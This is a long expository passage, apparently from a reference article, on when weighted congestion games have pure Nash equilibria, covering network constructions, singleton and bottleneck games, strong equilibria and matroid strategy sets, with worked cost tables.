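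The equivalence applies to sets of cost functions, so a particular game can still have both a cycle and an equilibrium. In an example by Milchtaich, players of weights 1 and 2 each choose one of two parallel links with cost function √x, and then one of two parallel links with cost function 0.35x. If they share a link in exactly one stage at every step, they can cycle as they do on the rectangle.

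| | Light player's cost | Heavy player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a √x link | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| Sharing a 0.35x link | 2.05 | 2.46 |
| Sharing neither | 1.35 | 2.11 |

The light player prefers to share a 0.35x link and the heavy player prefers to share a √x link, so they keep cycling unless one of them chooses a route that shares no link with the other's. All four outcomes in which they share no link are equilibria. If the same links formed the sides of a rectangle, with √x on one pair of opposite sides and 0.35x on the other, neither player could avoid the other and the game would have no pure equilibrium. A guarantee for all strategy sets must hold for both versions.

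Restricting players to single-resource strategies can greatly widen the range of cost functions that guarantee a pure equilibrium, although it did not change which ones guarantee a potential. Under this restriction, any cost functions that never decrease with the load guarantee a pure equilibrium. The cubic game has no equilibrium only because its players must use three resources at a time.

Later papers summarise these results in ways that seem to conflict. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* states that only affine costs always give a potential game, whereas *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) names linear and exponential costs. The first is right for exact potentials with weight-scaled costs, and the second for weighted potentials. With other costs, each game has to be checked separately for a pure equilibrium,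 and this problem is NP-hard.

### Queueing delays and road traffic

The cost functions x⁴, used in road planning, and 1/(u − x), used in telecommunications, are neither affine nor exponential. Harks and Klimm conclude that for each function there is a three-player game that uses it as the cost function of every resource and has no pure equilibrium.

The rectangle gives explicit examples when each short side is a single resource, each long side is several resources, and player 3 always uses both short sides. The first row shows the cubic game for comparison.

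| Cost of each resource | Resources on a long side | Weights of players 1, 2 and 3 | Player 1's cost, sharing a long / short side | Player 2's cost, sharing a long / short side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 62 / 66 | 81 / 80 |
| x⁴ | 6 | 1, 2, 2 | 567 / 631 | 742 / 721 |
| 1/(7 − x) | 5 | 1, 3, 2 | 23/12 / 22/12 | 26/12 / 27/12 |

In every row, players 1 and 2 disagree about which kind of side to share. For x⁴, when they share a long side, the load is 3 on each of its six resources and on the short side that player 1 shares with player 3, so player 1's cost is 6 × 81 + 81 = 567. When players 1 and 2 share a short side, the load there is 5, and player 1's cost is 6 × 1 + 625 = 631.

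If the sides are roads, the long ones are six times as long as the short ones. The table leaves out the time it takes to drive each road when it is empty. If opposite sides are alike, adding this time would not create an equilibrium. Each of a player's two routes consists of one long side and one short side, so both would get longer by the same amount of time.

The theorem concerns functions that are finite at every load, but the cost in the queueing example, 1/(u − x), becomes infinite at load u. In the table, the capacity is 7 and the three weights add up to 6, so no link can overload.

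Two-player games still always have a pure equilibrium when all links have the same capacity, but not always when capacities differ. In the last row, player 3 uses 2 units of capacity on the short sides, so the other players face a delay of 1/(5 − x) there. If we remove player 3 and give those links a capacity of 5, the two remaining players have the same costs as before, and the game has no pure equilibrium. Two carriers whose links all have the same capacity could therefore lose the guarantee of an equilibrium if they upgraded only some of the links.

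These examples also affect research on how inefficient selfish routing can be. Many results for polynomial costs compare the worst pure equilibrium with the best possible outcome, but a game with such costs may have no pure equilibrium. Harks and Klimm see this as a reason to also study the inefficiency of other solution concepts, including sink equilibria.

### Directed and undirected networks

The constructions so far allow a player's strategy to be any set of resources. In a network, a strategy must be a path, and roads added to create the required paths can also create unintended ones. Harks and Klimm address this by assuming that every edge has a strictly positive cost. A road with enough edges then has such a high total cost that players use it only if they have no other route.

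This is enough to prove both theorems for directed networks, where each edge carries traffic in only one direction. The two-player condition is the same as before, and for three or more players the costs must again be affine or exponential with a common exponent. The difficult part of the construction is the third player, who must use both short sides of the rectangle. Harks and Klimm connect these sides with a long road, so the third player travels along one short side, then the long road, then the other short side. Players 1 and 2 never take the long road because it costs them more than any sensible route. If costs could be negative, players might prefer long routes, and the argument would fail.

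In an undirected network, players can use an edge in either direction, and its cost depends on the total traffic in both directions. The rectangle is such a network, because the only two paths between opposite corners are the two ways round. The game with costs 2x² and 9x is therefore a network game without an equilibrium, and the two-player theorem holds unchanged for undirected networks.

The third player is harder to include here, because a road joining the two short sides would be open in both directions. Harks and Klimm instead use two fixed players, one on each short side, which gives four players in total. In the cubic game, for example, player 3 is replaced by two local players of weight 1, each travelling from one end of a short side to the other. If one of them stays on its own side, the other has a cost of at most 64 for doing the same and at least 78 for driving round the other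 three sides. If both drove round, either would gain by returning to its own side. Both must therefore stay on their short sides in any equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 then face the same costs as before, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

For general cost functions, Harks and Klimm add long roads near the corners to keep the local players in place. They prove that only the two familiar families of cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium on undirected networks with at least four players.

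The characterization leaves open the case of exactly three players on undirected networks. Affine or exponential costs guarantee an equilibrium there, and the two-player condition is still necessary, because the third player could travel on a separate edge. The open question is whether some other single shape, such as a·x³ + b, also guarantees an equilibrium for three players.

### One origin and one destination

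Harks and Klimm's network theorems apply to games where players may have different origins and destinations. When all players travel between the same two points, Harks and Klimm determine which cost functions guarantee the finite improvement property, but not which guarantee a pure equilibrium.

Players can be given a common origin and destination by adding a new origin with edges to all the old origins, and a new destination with edges from all the old destinations. The old improvement cycles remain, so the conditions for the finite improvement property stay the same. But players can now take routes that were previously available only to others, and some of the new outcomes may be equilibria, as in Milchtaich's example with parallel links.

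The permitted cost functions must be different in this case. Suppose all costs are positive and never rise with the load, as when users split fixed bills. Let everyone take the path that is cheapest when all players use it together. If one player switches to another path, the load stays the same on any edges the two paths share, and the new path's other edges carry less than they would if everyone used them. The player's new cost is therefore at least what that path would cost with everyone on it, which is no lower than the player's present cost. The outcome is thus an equilibrium for any weights and any mix of such cost functions. In games with several origins and destinations, costs that fall with the load guarantee an equilibrium only if they meet the conditions of the general theorems.

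Giving all players the same origin and destination does not guarantee a pure equilibrium if costs can be any increasing function of the load. Both players in Milchtaich's six-road game travel from O to D and can use every road, yet the game has no pure equilibrium. So no set of cost functions that contains all the constant, linear and quadratic functions in this game can guarantee one. The example does not settle whether a set whose functions all have the same shape can.

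Later work seems to have extended the theory in other directions and left both gaps open. Milchtaich asks which network shapes guarantee an equilibrium for all costs that never fall as the load rises, but does not fully answer the question for games in which everyone can use every edge. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (2020) lets the cost of one resource depend on the loads on others, as when traffic on one road delays traffic on a crossing road.

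The theorem for these broader games again allows two cases, affine and exponential. In the affine case, any two resources must affect each other equally. For example, if each unit of load on road A adds 3 minutes to road B, each unit on road B must add 3 minutes to road A. Two players of weights w_1 and w_2, one on each road, then add 3·w_1·w_2 to each other's weight-scaled costs. An exact potential requires this symmetry. In the exponential case, a resource's cost can depend only on its own load.

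## Single-resource choices and bottleneck costs

In a singleton game, every strategy is a single resource, as when a job runs on one machine. If costs never fall as the load rises, every such game has a pure equilibrium, regardless of the players' weights and which resources each player can use. Many of these games have no exact or weighted potential, so the proof uses a sorted list of the players' costs instead of a single number. The same argument works for bottleneck games, in which strategies can be any sets of resources and a player's cost is the highest cost among the resources they use.

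### Sorting the players' costs

We list the players' costs per unit of weight from highest to lowest and compare two lists at the first position where they differ, as in a dictionary. The list with the smaller number there is lower, so (12, 9, 9) is lower than (12, 12, 4).

Every improving move lowers the list. Suppose a player moves from resource e to resource f, and its cost falls from K to K′. The move affects only the players on these two resources:

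- Those left on e were paying K, and they now pay K or less because the load has fallen.
- Those already on f now pay K′, like the mover. This may be more than before, but it is less than K.

No player's cost has risen to K or above, so the entries above K are unchanged, and at least one entry equal to K, the mover's old cost, has been removed. Every improving move therefore lowers the list, so the game has the finite improvement property, and the outcome with the lowest list is a pure equilibrium.

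The costs must be unscaled, so that all players on a resource have the same cost. If costs were scaled by weight, a light player joining a heavy one could raise the heavy player's entry above K.

Fotakis, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2009), in *The structure and complexity of Nash equilibria for a selfish routing game*, showed that the assignment of players to parallel links with the lexicographically smallest sorted list of delays is an equilibrium, an idea they credit to Kurt Mehlhorn. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour, in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, showed that every improving move makes the sorted list of machine loads lexicographically smaller. The argument holds even in their most general model, where a job's weight can differ from machine to machine, because it requires only that a resource's delay or load never decreases when a player joins it.

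*Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) points out that listing the resources' costs instead of the players' can fail if a cost function is constant over some range of loads. Suppose two players of weight 1 share a resource that always costs 10, and one of them moves to an empty resource whose cost equals its load. The players' costs fall from (10, 10) to (10, 1), but the resources' costs rise from (10, 0) to (10, 1).

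### Three jobs on two machines

Suppose jobs 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3. At load x, machine A costs x² and machine B costs 4x. All three jobs start on A.

| Jobs on A | Jobs on B | Cost on A | Cost on B | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 36 | – | 36, 36, 36 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 25 | 4 | 25, 25, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 4 | 16 | 16, 16, 4 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 12, 9, 9 |

Job 1 moves to B, job 3 moves there too, and job 1 then returns to A. The last move raises job 2's cost from 4 to 9, but the list still falls because its first entry drops from 16 to 12. The jobs then stay where they are, since switching machines would raise job 1's cost to 16, job 2's to 20 and job 3's to 36.

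This game has no weighted potential. If job 3 is on A, moving job 2 from A to B adds 28 to the change in job 1's cost when job 1 makes the same move, and moving job 1 adds 15 to the corresponding change for job 2. If job 3 is on B, the amounts are 16 and 9. A weighted potential would need λ_1/λ_2 to equal both 28/15 and 16/9, which is impossible.

The list does give a generalised ordinal potential. Harks and colleagues turn it into a single number by raising each cost to a large power M and adding the results. A high power is sometimes necessary. Suppose a player with cost 10 joins nine players with cost 1 each, and all ten then have cost 9. The sum of the costs rises from 19 to 90, but the sum of their 22nd powers falls. In a game with n players, if all costs are whole numbers no greater than K, any M above K · ln n is enough.

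### How quickly the jobs settle

An equilibrium is easy to construct when every player can use every resource. Fotakis and colleagues add the players one at a time, heaviest first, and put each on the link that is best for it at that point. A later arrival may raise the costs of heavier players already on its link, but it never gives them a reason to move. If a player of weight w finds e at least as good as f, then

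c_e(x_e + w) ≤ c_f(x_f + w) ≤ c_f(x_f + w_j)

for every heavier player j on e. Here x_e and x_f are the loads before the new player joins. The left side is what player j now pays, and the right side is no more than it would pay on f. The inequality holds for any costs that never fall with the load.

For the three jobs above, this method puts job 3 on A and the other two on B. That outcome is also an equilibrium, with the list (12, 12, 9). (The paper's introduction gives the order as lightest first, which can fail. On two identical links, players of weights 1, 2 and 3 would end up with the first and third together, and the lightest would then want to move.)

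Order also matters if the jobs start from an arbitrary assignment and move by themselves. Even-Dar and colleagues studied identical machines on which each mover goes to its best machine. If the heaviest job that wants to move always goes first, n jobs settle in at most n moves, because a job that has moved wants to leave only if a heavier one arrives. If the lightest always goes first, settling can take far longer. Their lower bound for K different weights and K + 1 machines is (n/K)^K / (2 · K!) moves, which is more than ten trillion for 1,000 jobs, ten weights and eleven machines. If the mover is chosen at random, the expected number of moves is at most n(n + 1)/2.

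### Falling costs

Singleton games also have the finite improvement property if costs never rise with the load, as when users split a fixed bill. Harks and Klimm sort the players' costs from lowest to highest. Suppose a player's move from e to f lowers its cost from K to K′. Players left on e then have costs of at least K. Players already on f had costs of at least K′ before the move and now have costs of exactly K′. The entries below K′ therefore stay the same, and the number of entries equal to K′ increases. The new sorted list is lower in dictionary order because, at the first position where the lists differ, it has K′ and the old list had a larger number.

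Neither list works if some resources' costs rise with load and others' fall. Harks and Klimm proved that two-player singleton games still have a pure equilibrium for any mixture of monotonic costs. If some costs fall, their proof starts with both players on the falling-cost resource that has the lowest cost when they share it, and reaches an equilibrium in at most three best replies.

However, other improving moves can cycle. In one example, a light player of weight 1 and a heavy player of weight 2 can each use any of five resources.

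| Load | Cost of g | Cost of f1 | Cost of f2 | Cost of f3 | Cost of f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Only g becomes cheaper with load. Both players start there, and these eight moves bring them back:

| Move | Mover's cost |
|---|---|
| Heavy player, g to f1 | 3 to 2 |
| Light player, g to f1 | 10 to 9 |
| Heavy player, f1 to f2 | 9 to 8 |
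| Light player, f1 to f3 | 2 to 1 |
| Heavy player, f2 to f3 | 8 to 7 |
| Light player, f3 to f4 | 7 to 6 |
| Heavy player, f3 to g | 7 to 5 |
| Light player, f4 to g | 6 to 3 |

The cycle depends on its fifth move, in which the heavy player chooses f3 at a cost of 7, although f1 would cost only 2. If the heavy player chose f1, the players would be in equilibrium, with a cost of 1 for the light player on f3 and 2 for the heavy player on f1. For unrestricted strategy sets, any continuous cost functions that guarantee an equilibrium also guarantee the finite improvement property. This game shows that the same is not true of singleton games.

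### Three players without an equilibrium

A singleton game with three players can lack a pure equilibrium if it mixes rising and falling costs. Harks and Klimm give an example with three resources and players of weights 1, 2 and 4.

| Load | Cost of f | Cost of g | Cost of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

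Player 1, with weight 1, chooses g or h. Player 2, with weight 2, chooses f or g. Player 3, with weight 4, chooses f or h. Each resource is available to exactly two players. Only g has a cost that decreases as its load increases.

Each player's best choice depends on just one of the others:

- Player 1 prefers g if player 2 is there, because g then costs 1 instead of 5. Otherwise it prefers h, which costs at most 4.
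- Player 2 prefers f if player 3 is on h, because f then costs 0. If player 3 is on f, it prefers g, which costs 1 instead of 3.
- Player 3 prefers h, at a cost of 2, if player 1 is on g. If player 1 is on h, it prefers f, which costs 3 instead of 4.

Suppose player 1 is on g in an equilibrium. Then player 3 must be on h, so player 2 must be on f, and player 1 would gain by leaving g. If player 1 is on h instead, player 3 must be on f and player 2 on g, so player 1 would gain by joining player 2 on g. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

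The table shows the resulting cycle, with costs per unit of weight.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Costs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | g | h | 1, 1, 2 | Player 2 to f, for 0 |
| g | f | h | 5, 0, 2 | Player 1 to h, for 4 |
| h | f | h | 4, 0, 4 | Player 3 to f, for 3 |
| h | f | f | 2, 3, 3 | Player 2 to g, for 1 |
| h | g | f | 2, 1, 3 | Player 1 to g, for 1 |
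| g | g | f | 1, 1, 3 | Player 3 to h, for 2 |

The last move leads back to the first row. In each of these six outcomes, only one player has an improving move. In the other two outcomes, (g, f, f) and (h, g, h), several players have improving moves, all of which lead into the cycle.

### When everyone can use every resource

The counterexample depends on restricting which resources each player can use. If all three players could use every resource, and costs at load 7 were the same as at load 6, they could all use g at zero cost. Harks and Klimm proved that any singleton game with continuous monotonic costs has a pure equilibrium if every player can use every resource.

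The proof builds the equilibrium step by step. All players start on the falling-cost resource that has the lowest cost when everyone uses it, so nobody wants to move to another falling-cost resource. If anyone wants to move to a rising-cost resource, the lightest player does too, because it would add the least load there. The lightest player moves, and the players on rising-cost resources then make best replies among themselves until they settle. The sorted list guarantees that they do. The remaining players then gather on whichever falling-cost resource now has the lowest cost for their total weight. These steps repeat until none of the remaining players wants to move to a rising-cost resource.

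None of the players who have left the falling-cost resources wants to return. Each departure never lowers the cost of these resources for those who remain. A returning player would lower the cost of the resource they join, but by no more than the last player to leave would, since that player is the heaviest who has left. Even that player would have a higher cost on any falling-cost resource than any player now has on a rising-cost one.

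Each round moves one player out of the group, so there are at most n rounds. This construction specifies who moves and when. Players who make arbitrary improving moves can still cycle, as in the eight-move example, where both players had access to every resource.

### Paying only for the bottleneck

The speed of a data stream often depends on the most congested link in its path. In a bottleneck game, player i therefore pays

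C_i(s) = max c_e(x_e(s)), taken over the resources e in s_i.

If every strategy is a single resource, the bottleneck cost equals the summed cost. With larger strategies, the two kinds of cost can give very different games. The earlier game with cubic costs on a rectangle has no equilibrium when costs are summed. In that game, player 1 lowers its summed cost from 66 to 62 by sharing a long side with player 2 instead of a short one. This raises player 2's cost, the highest entry in the sorted list, from 80 to 81, so the sorted-list argument fails.

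With bottleneck costs, each of the three players has cost 27 when players 1 and 2 share a long side and 64 when they share a short side. Players 1 and 2 now both prefer to share a long side, and the two outcomes in which they do are equilibria.

Harks and colleagues proved that every bottleneck game with arbitrary strategy sets has a pure equilibrium if resource costs never fall as players join. Their proof also allows a group of players, called a coalition, to change strategies together if this lowers every member's cost.

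Let K be the highest cost of any coalition member before the move. After the move, every member's cost is below K, so every resource that a member uses has a cost below K. This includes every resource whose cost has risen, because at least one member must have joined it. An outsider's cost can rise only if the cost of one of its resources rises, so its new cost is also below K. Therefore, no player whose cost was K or more has a higher cost than before, and no player whose cost was below K reaches K. At least one coalition member's cost has dropped from K to a lower value, so the sorted list falls.

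### Strong equilibria

The lowest list thus belongs to a strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition of any size can lower the cost of all its members by changing strategies. In a finite bottleneck game, any sequence of improving moves by coalitions and single players eventually reaches a strong equilibrium. According to Harks and colleagues, Banner and Orda had previously shown only that sequences of best replies by single players end.

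Harks and colleagues use two players on zigzag paths to show that a pure equilibrium of a bottleneck game need not be strong. In a simple version, two parallel roads run from O to D, and each has a first and a second half that cost x at load x. Two one-way links, one in each direction, join the midpoints and always cost 2. Suppose two players of weight 1 start on different roads and each crosses to the other road at the midpoint. Each player's bottleneck cost is then 2, the cost of its link. A player who stays on one road instead must share a half with the other player, which also costs 2. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, but if both stop crossing, each has a road to itself and a bottleneck cost of 1.

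The sorted-list argument still works when a resource's cost depends on who its users are as well as on their total weight. Harks and colleagues apply this to wireless terminals choosing between base stations. Each pair of terminals has its own level of interference, and a station's cost is the sum of these levels over all pairs connected to it. Adding a terminal never lowers this sum, so a strong equilibrium always exists.

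The outcome with the lowest list also has the smallest possible highest cost. It is fair in that any other outcome that lowers one player's cost raises the cost of another player whose cost was already at least as high. Its combined cost can still be high. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* constructs singleton games with polynomial costs of degree d in which even the best equilibrium has a combined weight-scaled cost at least on the order of 2^d/d times the lowest possible.

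*Computing pure Nash and strong equilibria in bottleneck congestion games* (Harks, Hoefer and colleagues, 2012) gives a method for finding a strong equilibrium when all players have equal weights. The method starts by setting the limit on every resource to n, the total number of players. At each step, it takes the resource that would cost the most at its current limit and lowers that limit by one. If the players can no longer all find strategies within the limits, it restores the limit, fixes the strategies of the players using that resource, and continues with the remaining players. The method is fast if all players share the same origin and destination, but finding a strong equilibrium is NP-hard for networks with two origin–destination pairs. Even with a single pair, where finding a strong equilibrium is fast, it is NP-hard to tell whether any coalition can gain by deviating from a given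 outcome.

With summed costs, strong equilibria may not exist even for players of equal weight. Some users care about both summed and bottleneck costs, such as the total delay along a path and the capacity of its narrowest link. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* describes a model in which each player's cost is a weighted average of a sum and a maximum. In this model, players of equal weight always have a pure equilibrium if they each choose a single resource, but may have none if they choose several, even when their strategies form the bases of a matroid.

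## Matroid strategy sets and the shape of networks

The sorted-list argument works when each player uses one resource, but it fails for the cubic game on a rectangle, where players use three at a time. A version of the argument still works for strategies with several resources if any player who can improve can do so by swapping a single resource for another. This holds when each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid.

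### The exchange axiom

A player's strategies form the bases of a matroid if they satisfy the exchange axiom: for any two strategies S and T, and any resource e in S but not in T, there is a resource f in T but not in S such that S − e + f, the set obtained from S by replacing e with f, is also a strategy. It follows that all of the player's strategies contain the same number of resources.

Two examples cover many applications:

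- **Choosing any k machines.** A job that needs k machines from a list can replace any one of them with any other machine on the list and still have k.
- **Choosing a spanning tree.** A firm rents cables to connect all its offices and uses no more cables than it needs. If it gives up cable e, its offices split into two groups. Any other spanning tree T contains a cable f between the two groups, and renting f reconnects them.

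The routes through a network usually do not form the bases of a matroid. For example, if a driver can take either road f or roads g and h in sequence, swapping one road for another cannot turn the first route into the second.

In a matroid game, each player has its own matroid, so one job may need two machines and another five.

### Improving one swap at a time

While the other players keep their strategies, each resource e has a fixed cost p_e for player i, equal to c_e(x_e) if player i already uses e and c_e(x_e + w_i) if it does not. Suppose a job needs two of four machines and is using the two that cost 9 and 7, while the others would cost 5 and 6. Its best response is to use the other two, and it can switch one machine at a time. Replacing the machine that costs 9 with the one that costs 5 lowers its total from 16 to 12, and replacing the machine that costs 7 with the one that costs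 6 lowers the total to 11.

A player in a matroid game can always reach a best response by swapping one resource at a time, lowering their cost with each swap. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* gives a short proof. Suppose S is not a best response. Among the strategies that cost less than S, let T be one that differs from S in the fewest resources, and suppose it differs in two or more. A stronger form of the exchange axiom, which every matroid satisfies, gives a resource e in S but not T and a resource f in T but not S such that S − e + f and T − f + e are both strategies. Both are closer to S than T is, so neither costs less than S.

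- Since S − e + f costs at least as much as S, p_f ≥ p_e.
- Since T − f + e costs at least as much as S, it costs more than T, so p_e > p_f.

These contradict each other, so T differs from S by a single swap. A player who keeps making such swaps lowers its cost each time and stops at a best response.

### The existence theorem

In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking prove that every weighted matroid game with non-decreasing costs has a pure equilibrium. They record each resource's cost and load as a pair, sort the pairs from highest to lowest cost, with ties broken by higher load, and compare the resulting lists in dictionary order.

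Suppose a player lowers its cost by swapping e for f. The load on e falls and its cost does not rise, so e's new pair is lower than its old one. The new cost of f is less than the old cost of e, so f's new pair is also lower than e's old one. No other pair changes. The list has lost e's old pair and gained no pair as high, so it is lower than before. Since there are finitely many outcomes, the swaps must end, and they end only when no player has an improving swap. By the previous argument, no player then has an improving move of any kind.

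The list includes loads because a list of resource costs alone can rise when a cost function is constant over some range. In the previous section's example, the costs rose from (10, 0) to (10, 1). With loads included, the first pair's cost stays at 10 while its load drops from 2 to 1, so the list falls.

### Which moves are certain to end

The proof covers any sequence of single-resource swaps that each lower the moving player's cost. It also covers what Ackermann and colleagues call lazy best responses, which are best responses that a player can break down into such swaps. A best response that exchanges as few resources as possible is always lazy.

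Other best responses can cycle. Along with the swaps that lower its cost, a player may exchange a resource for another of equal cost, and this can raise the list. Ackermann and colleagues report a weighted matroid game in which such moves go on forever. Some of the cost functions in that game have flat stretches, and Ackermann and colleagues leave open whether best responses can also cycle when every cost function is strictly increasing.

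Improving moves that are not best responses can cycle even with strictly increasing costs. Milchtaich's earlier example, in which each of two players chooses one of two links costing √x and then one of two links costing 0.35x, is a matroid game. In its cycle, the light player changes both links at once and lowers its cost from 2.08 to 2.05. If it changed only the √x link, its cost would fall to 1.35 and the players would be in equilibrium. Changing the second link as well raises its cost back to 2.05 and also raises the sorted list.

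Lazy best responses can also take many steps to reach an equilibrium. However, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking showed in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (2006) that when players have equal weight, every sequence of best responses in a matroid game is short. They numbered the possible resource costs from lowest to highest, giving equal costs the same number, so n players and m resources need at most n·m numbers. In a matroid, the lowest-cost strategy depends only on the order of the resource costs, so replacing the costs with these numbers leaves the best responses unchanged. If no player uses more than r resources, Rosenthal's potential for the new costs is at most n²·m·r. Each best response that improves the player's cost lowers this potential by at least 1, so there can be at most n²·m·r such steps.

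This argument depends on Rosenthal's potential, which requires equal weights. Ackermann and colleagues found games with weights of 1 and 2 in which the length of some best-response sequences grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game, even though each player chooses a single resource and the costs are not especially large.

### Why the theorem stops at matroids

Ackermann and colleagues also proved a converse. If a collection of strategies does not form the bases of a matroid, and no strategy in it contains another, then there is a weighted game with positive, non-decreasing costs and no pure equilibrium in which two players both have strategy sets of this form.

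The proof shows that any such collection contains a choice between one resource and two. If the exchange axiom fails, there are strategies X and Y and a resource e in X but not in Y that no single resource of Y can replace. From the strategies that use only resources in X and Y, without e, the proof uses a strategy that has the fewest resources outside X.

- If it adds two or more, a player who gives up e must take on all of them. The choice is between e and two of the added resources.
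- If it adds only one, it must leave out at least two resources of X, since otherwise it would be a single swap for e. The choice is between the added resource and two of those left out.

Very high costs on the resources outside X and Y keep players from using them, and very low costs on the remaining resources make those irrelevant. Each player can then only choose between one resource and two.

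The last step is to decide which resources the two players share. Ackermann and colleagues let player 1 choose between f and the pair g, h, and player 2 between g and the pair f, h. Player 1 has weight 2 and player 2 has weight 1.

| Resource | Cost at load 1 | Cost at load 2 | Cost at load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| g | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| h | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The resources could be three two-way roads that connect three towns in a triangle. Each player travels between two of the towns and can drive directly or go through the third.

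| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | g | 20 | 5 | Player 1 to g and h, for 19 |
| g and h | g | 19 | 15 | Player 2 to f and h, for 11 |
| g and h | f and h | 22 | 11 | Player 1 to f, for 21 |
| f | f and h | 21 | 24 | Player 2 to g, for 5 |

Ackermann and colleagues therefore call the matroid property maximal, meaning that no weaker condition on each player's strategy set, taken separately, guarantees an equilibrium for all non-decreasing costs. Some games with other strategy sets still have an equilibrium for all such costs, because the construction depends on choosing how the two players' sets overlap. For example, if both players chose between f and the pair g, h, then g and h would always carry the same load and act as one resource. The game would in effect be a singleton game, which has an equilibrium for any weights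 and any non-decreasing costs.

The condition also doesn't depend on strategies that contain another strategy, because a player gains nothing from extra resources when costs are non-negative. For example, a job that needs at least two machines can be treated as one that needs exactly two.

### Costs that depend on who the users are

The proof of the existence theorem barely uses the weights. It requires that all users of a resource have the same cost there, and that this cost never falls when another player joins. Takazawa (2019), in *Generalizations of Weighted Matroid Congestion Games*, therefore lets each resource's cost be any function of the set of players using it that meets these conditions. Every matroid game with such costs has a pure equilibrium. In the proof, the number of users replaces the load in the sorted list.

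This covers jobs whose weight differs from machine to machine, and wireless terminals that interfere more with some terminals than with others. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) uses the same swaps to extend existence results from singleton games to matroid games in which resources give some players priority over others.

### Other ways of combining costs

Takazawa's later paper, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*, lets a player's cost be any function g of its resources' costs, not just their sum, as long as g ignores their order and meets one other condition. For any numbers a and b, changing one cost from a to b must either never raise g or never lower it, whatever the player's other costs are. If all players' strategies have the same size and adding users to a resource never lowers its cost, every matroid game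 with such a function has a pure equilibrium.

One example is the L^p norm, which combines costs c_1, …, c_r into

(c_1^p + … + c_r^p)^(1/p), where p ≥ 1.

For costs of 3 and 4, this gives 7 if p = 1 and 5 if p = 2, and it approaches the larger cost, 4, as p grows. For these norms, the result also follows from the theorem of Ackermann and colleagues. A player minimises the norm by minimising the sum of the p-th powers, so replacing every cost function with its p-th power gives an ordinary weighted matroid game with the same equilibria. This argument does not require strategies of equal size.

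(If g is the maximum, a single swap may not be enough to lower a player's cost. A player using two machines that each cost 10 still has a cost of 10 after replacing one of them with a machine that costs 5. The paper's proof overlooks this case, but the theorem is still true, because the swap lowers the sorted list even though the player's cost stays the same.)

The guarantee can fail when a player's cost averages a sum and a maximum. *Congestion Games with Mixed Objectives* (Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik, 2016) gives a counterexample with two players of equal weight. Every resource has a delay and a separate bottleneck cost, and each player's cost is half their total delay plus half their highest bottleneck cost. Player 1 chooses any three of the resources r1 to r6, and player 2 chooses any two of r4 to r7.

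| Resource | Delay with x users | Bottleneck cost with x users |
|---|---|---|
| r1, r2, r3 | 0 | 200x |
| r4, r5 | 20x | 50x |
| r6 | 8x | 80x |
| r7 | 0 | 160x |

Player 1's best response is always {r1, r2, r3} or {r4, r5, r6}. Player 2's best response to either of these is {r4, r5} or {r6, r7}.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2, r3 | r4, r5 | 100 | 45 | Player 1 to r4, r5, r6, for 94 |
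| r4, r5, r6 | r4, r5 | 94 | 90 | Player 2 to r6, r7, for 88 |
| r4, r5, r6 | r6, r7 | 108 | 88 | Player 1 to r1, r2, r3, for 100 |
| r1, r2, r3 | r6, r7 | 100 | 84 | Player 2 to r4, r5, for 45 |

In the first row, player 1 can lower its cost by 6 by replacing all three of its resources, but no single swap helps. If it replaces only r1 with r4, its highest bottleneck cost is still 200 and its delay rises by 40, so its cost rises from 100 to 120. Whether r4 is better than r1 depends on what else player 1 uses, and the condition on g rules out this dependence. Feldotto and colleagues also show that deciding whether a matroid game with mixed costs has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard.

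An equilibrium is again guaranteed if each resource's bottleneck cost is a non-decreasing function of its delay, with the same function for every resource. The two costs then rank the resources in the same order. In a matroid, a strategy with the lowest possible sum of delays also has the lowest possible maximum delay, since otherwise the player could lower the sum by swapping its highest-delay resource for one with a lower delay. An equilibrium for the delays alone is therefore an equilibrium for the mixed costs. Feldotto and colleagues proved this for players of equal weight, and Takazawa extended it to weighted players.

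The players' strategies must still form a matroid. Feldotto and colleagues give a non-matroid game in which the two costs are identical and linear on every resource, but one player considers only the sum and the other only the maximum. The player who considers the maximum is willing to use many low-cost resources, while the other would rather share one high-cost resource than several low-cost ones. The players keep switching strategies in a cycle, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

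### When routes form a matroid

In a network, swapping one road in a route for another gives a complete route only if both roads join the same two junctions. Milchtaich concludes that a player's routes form the bases of a matroid only if the roads open to that player are parallel links, or groups of parallel links in series. The matroid theorem therefore covers a traveller who chooses one of several ferries and then one of several trains, but not one who could also fly the whole way.

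The converse theorem does not settle what happens on other networks. Its construction rearranges the resources in each player's strategies, and the rearranged strategies may not be routes in the original network.

### Milchtaich's question

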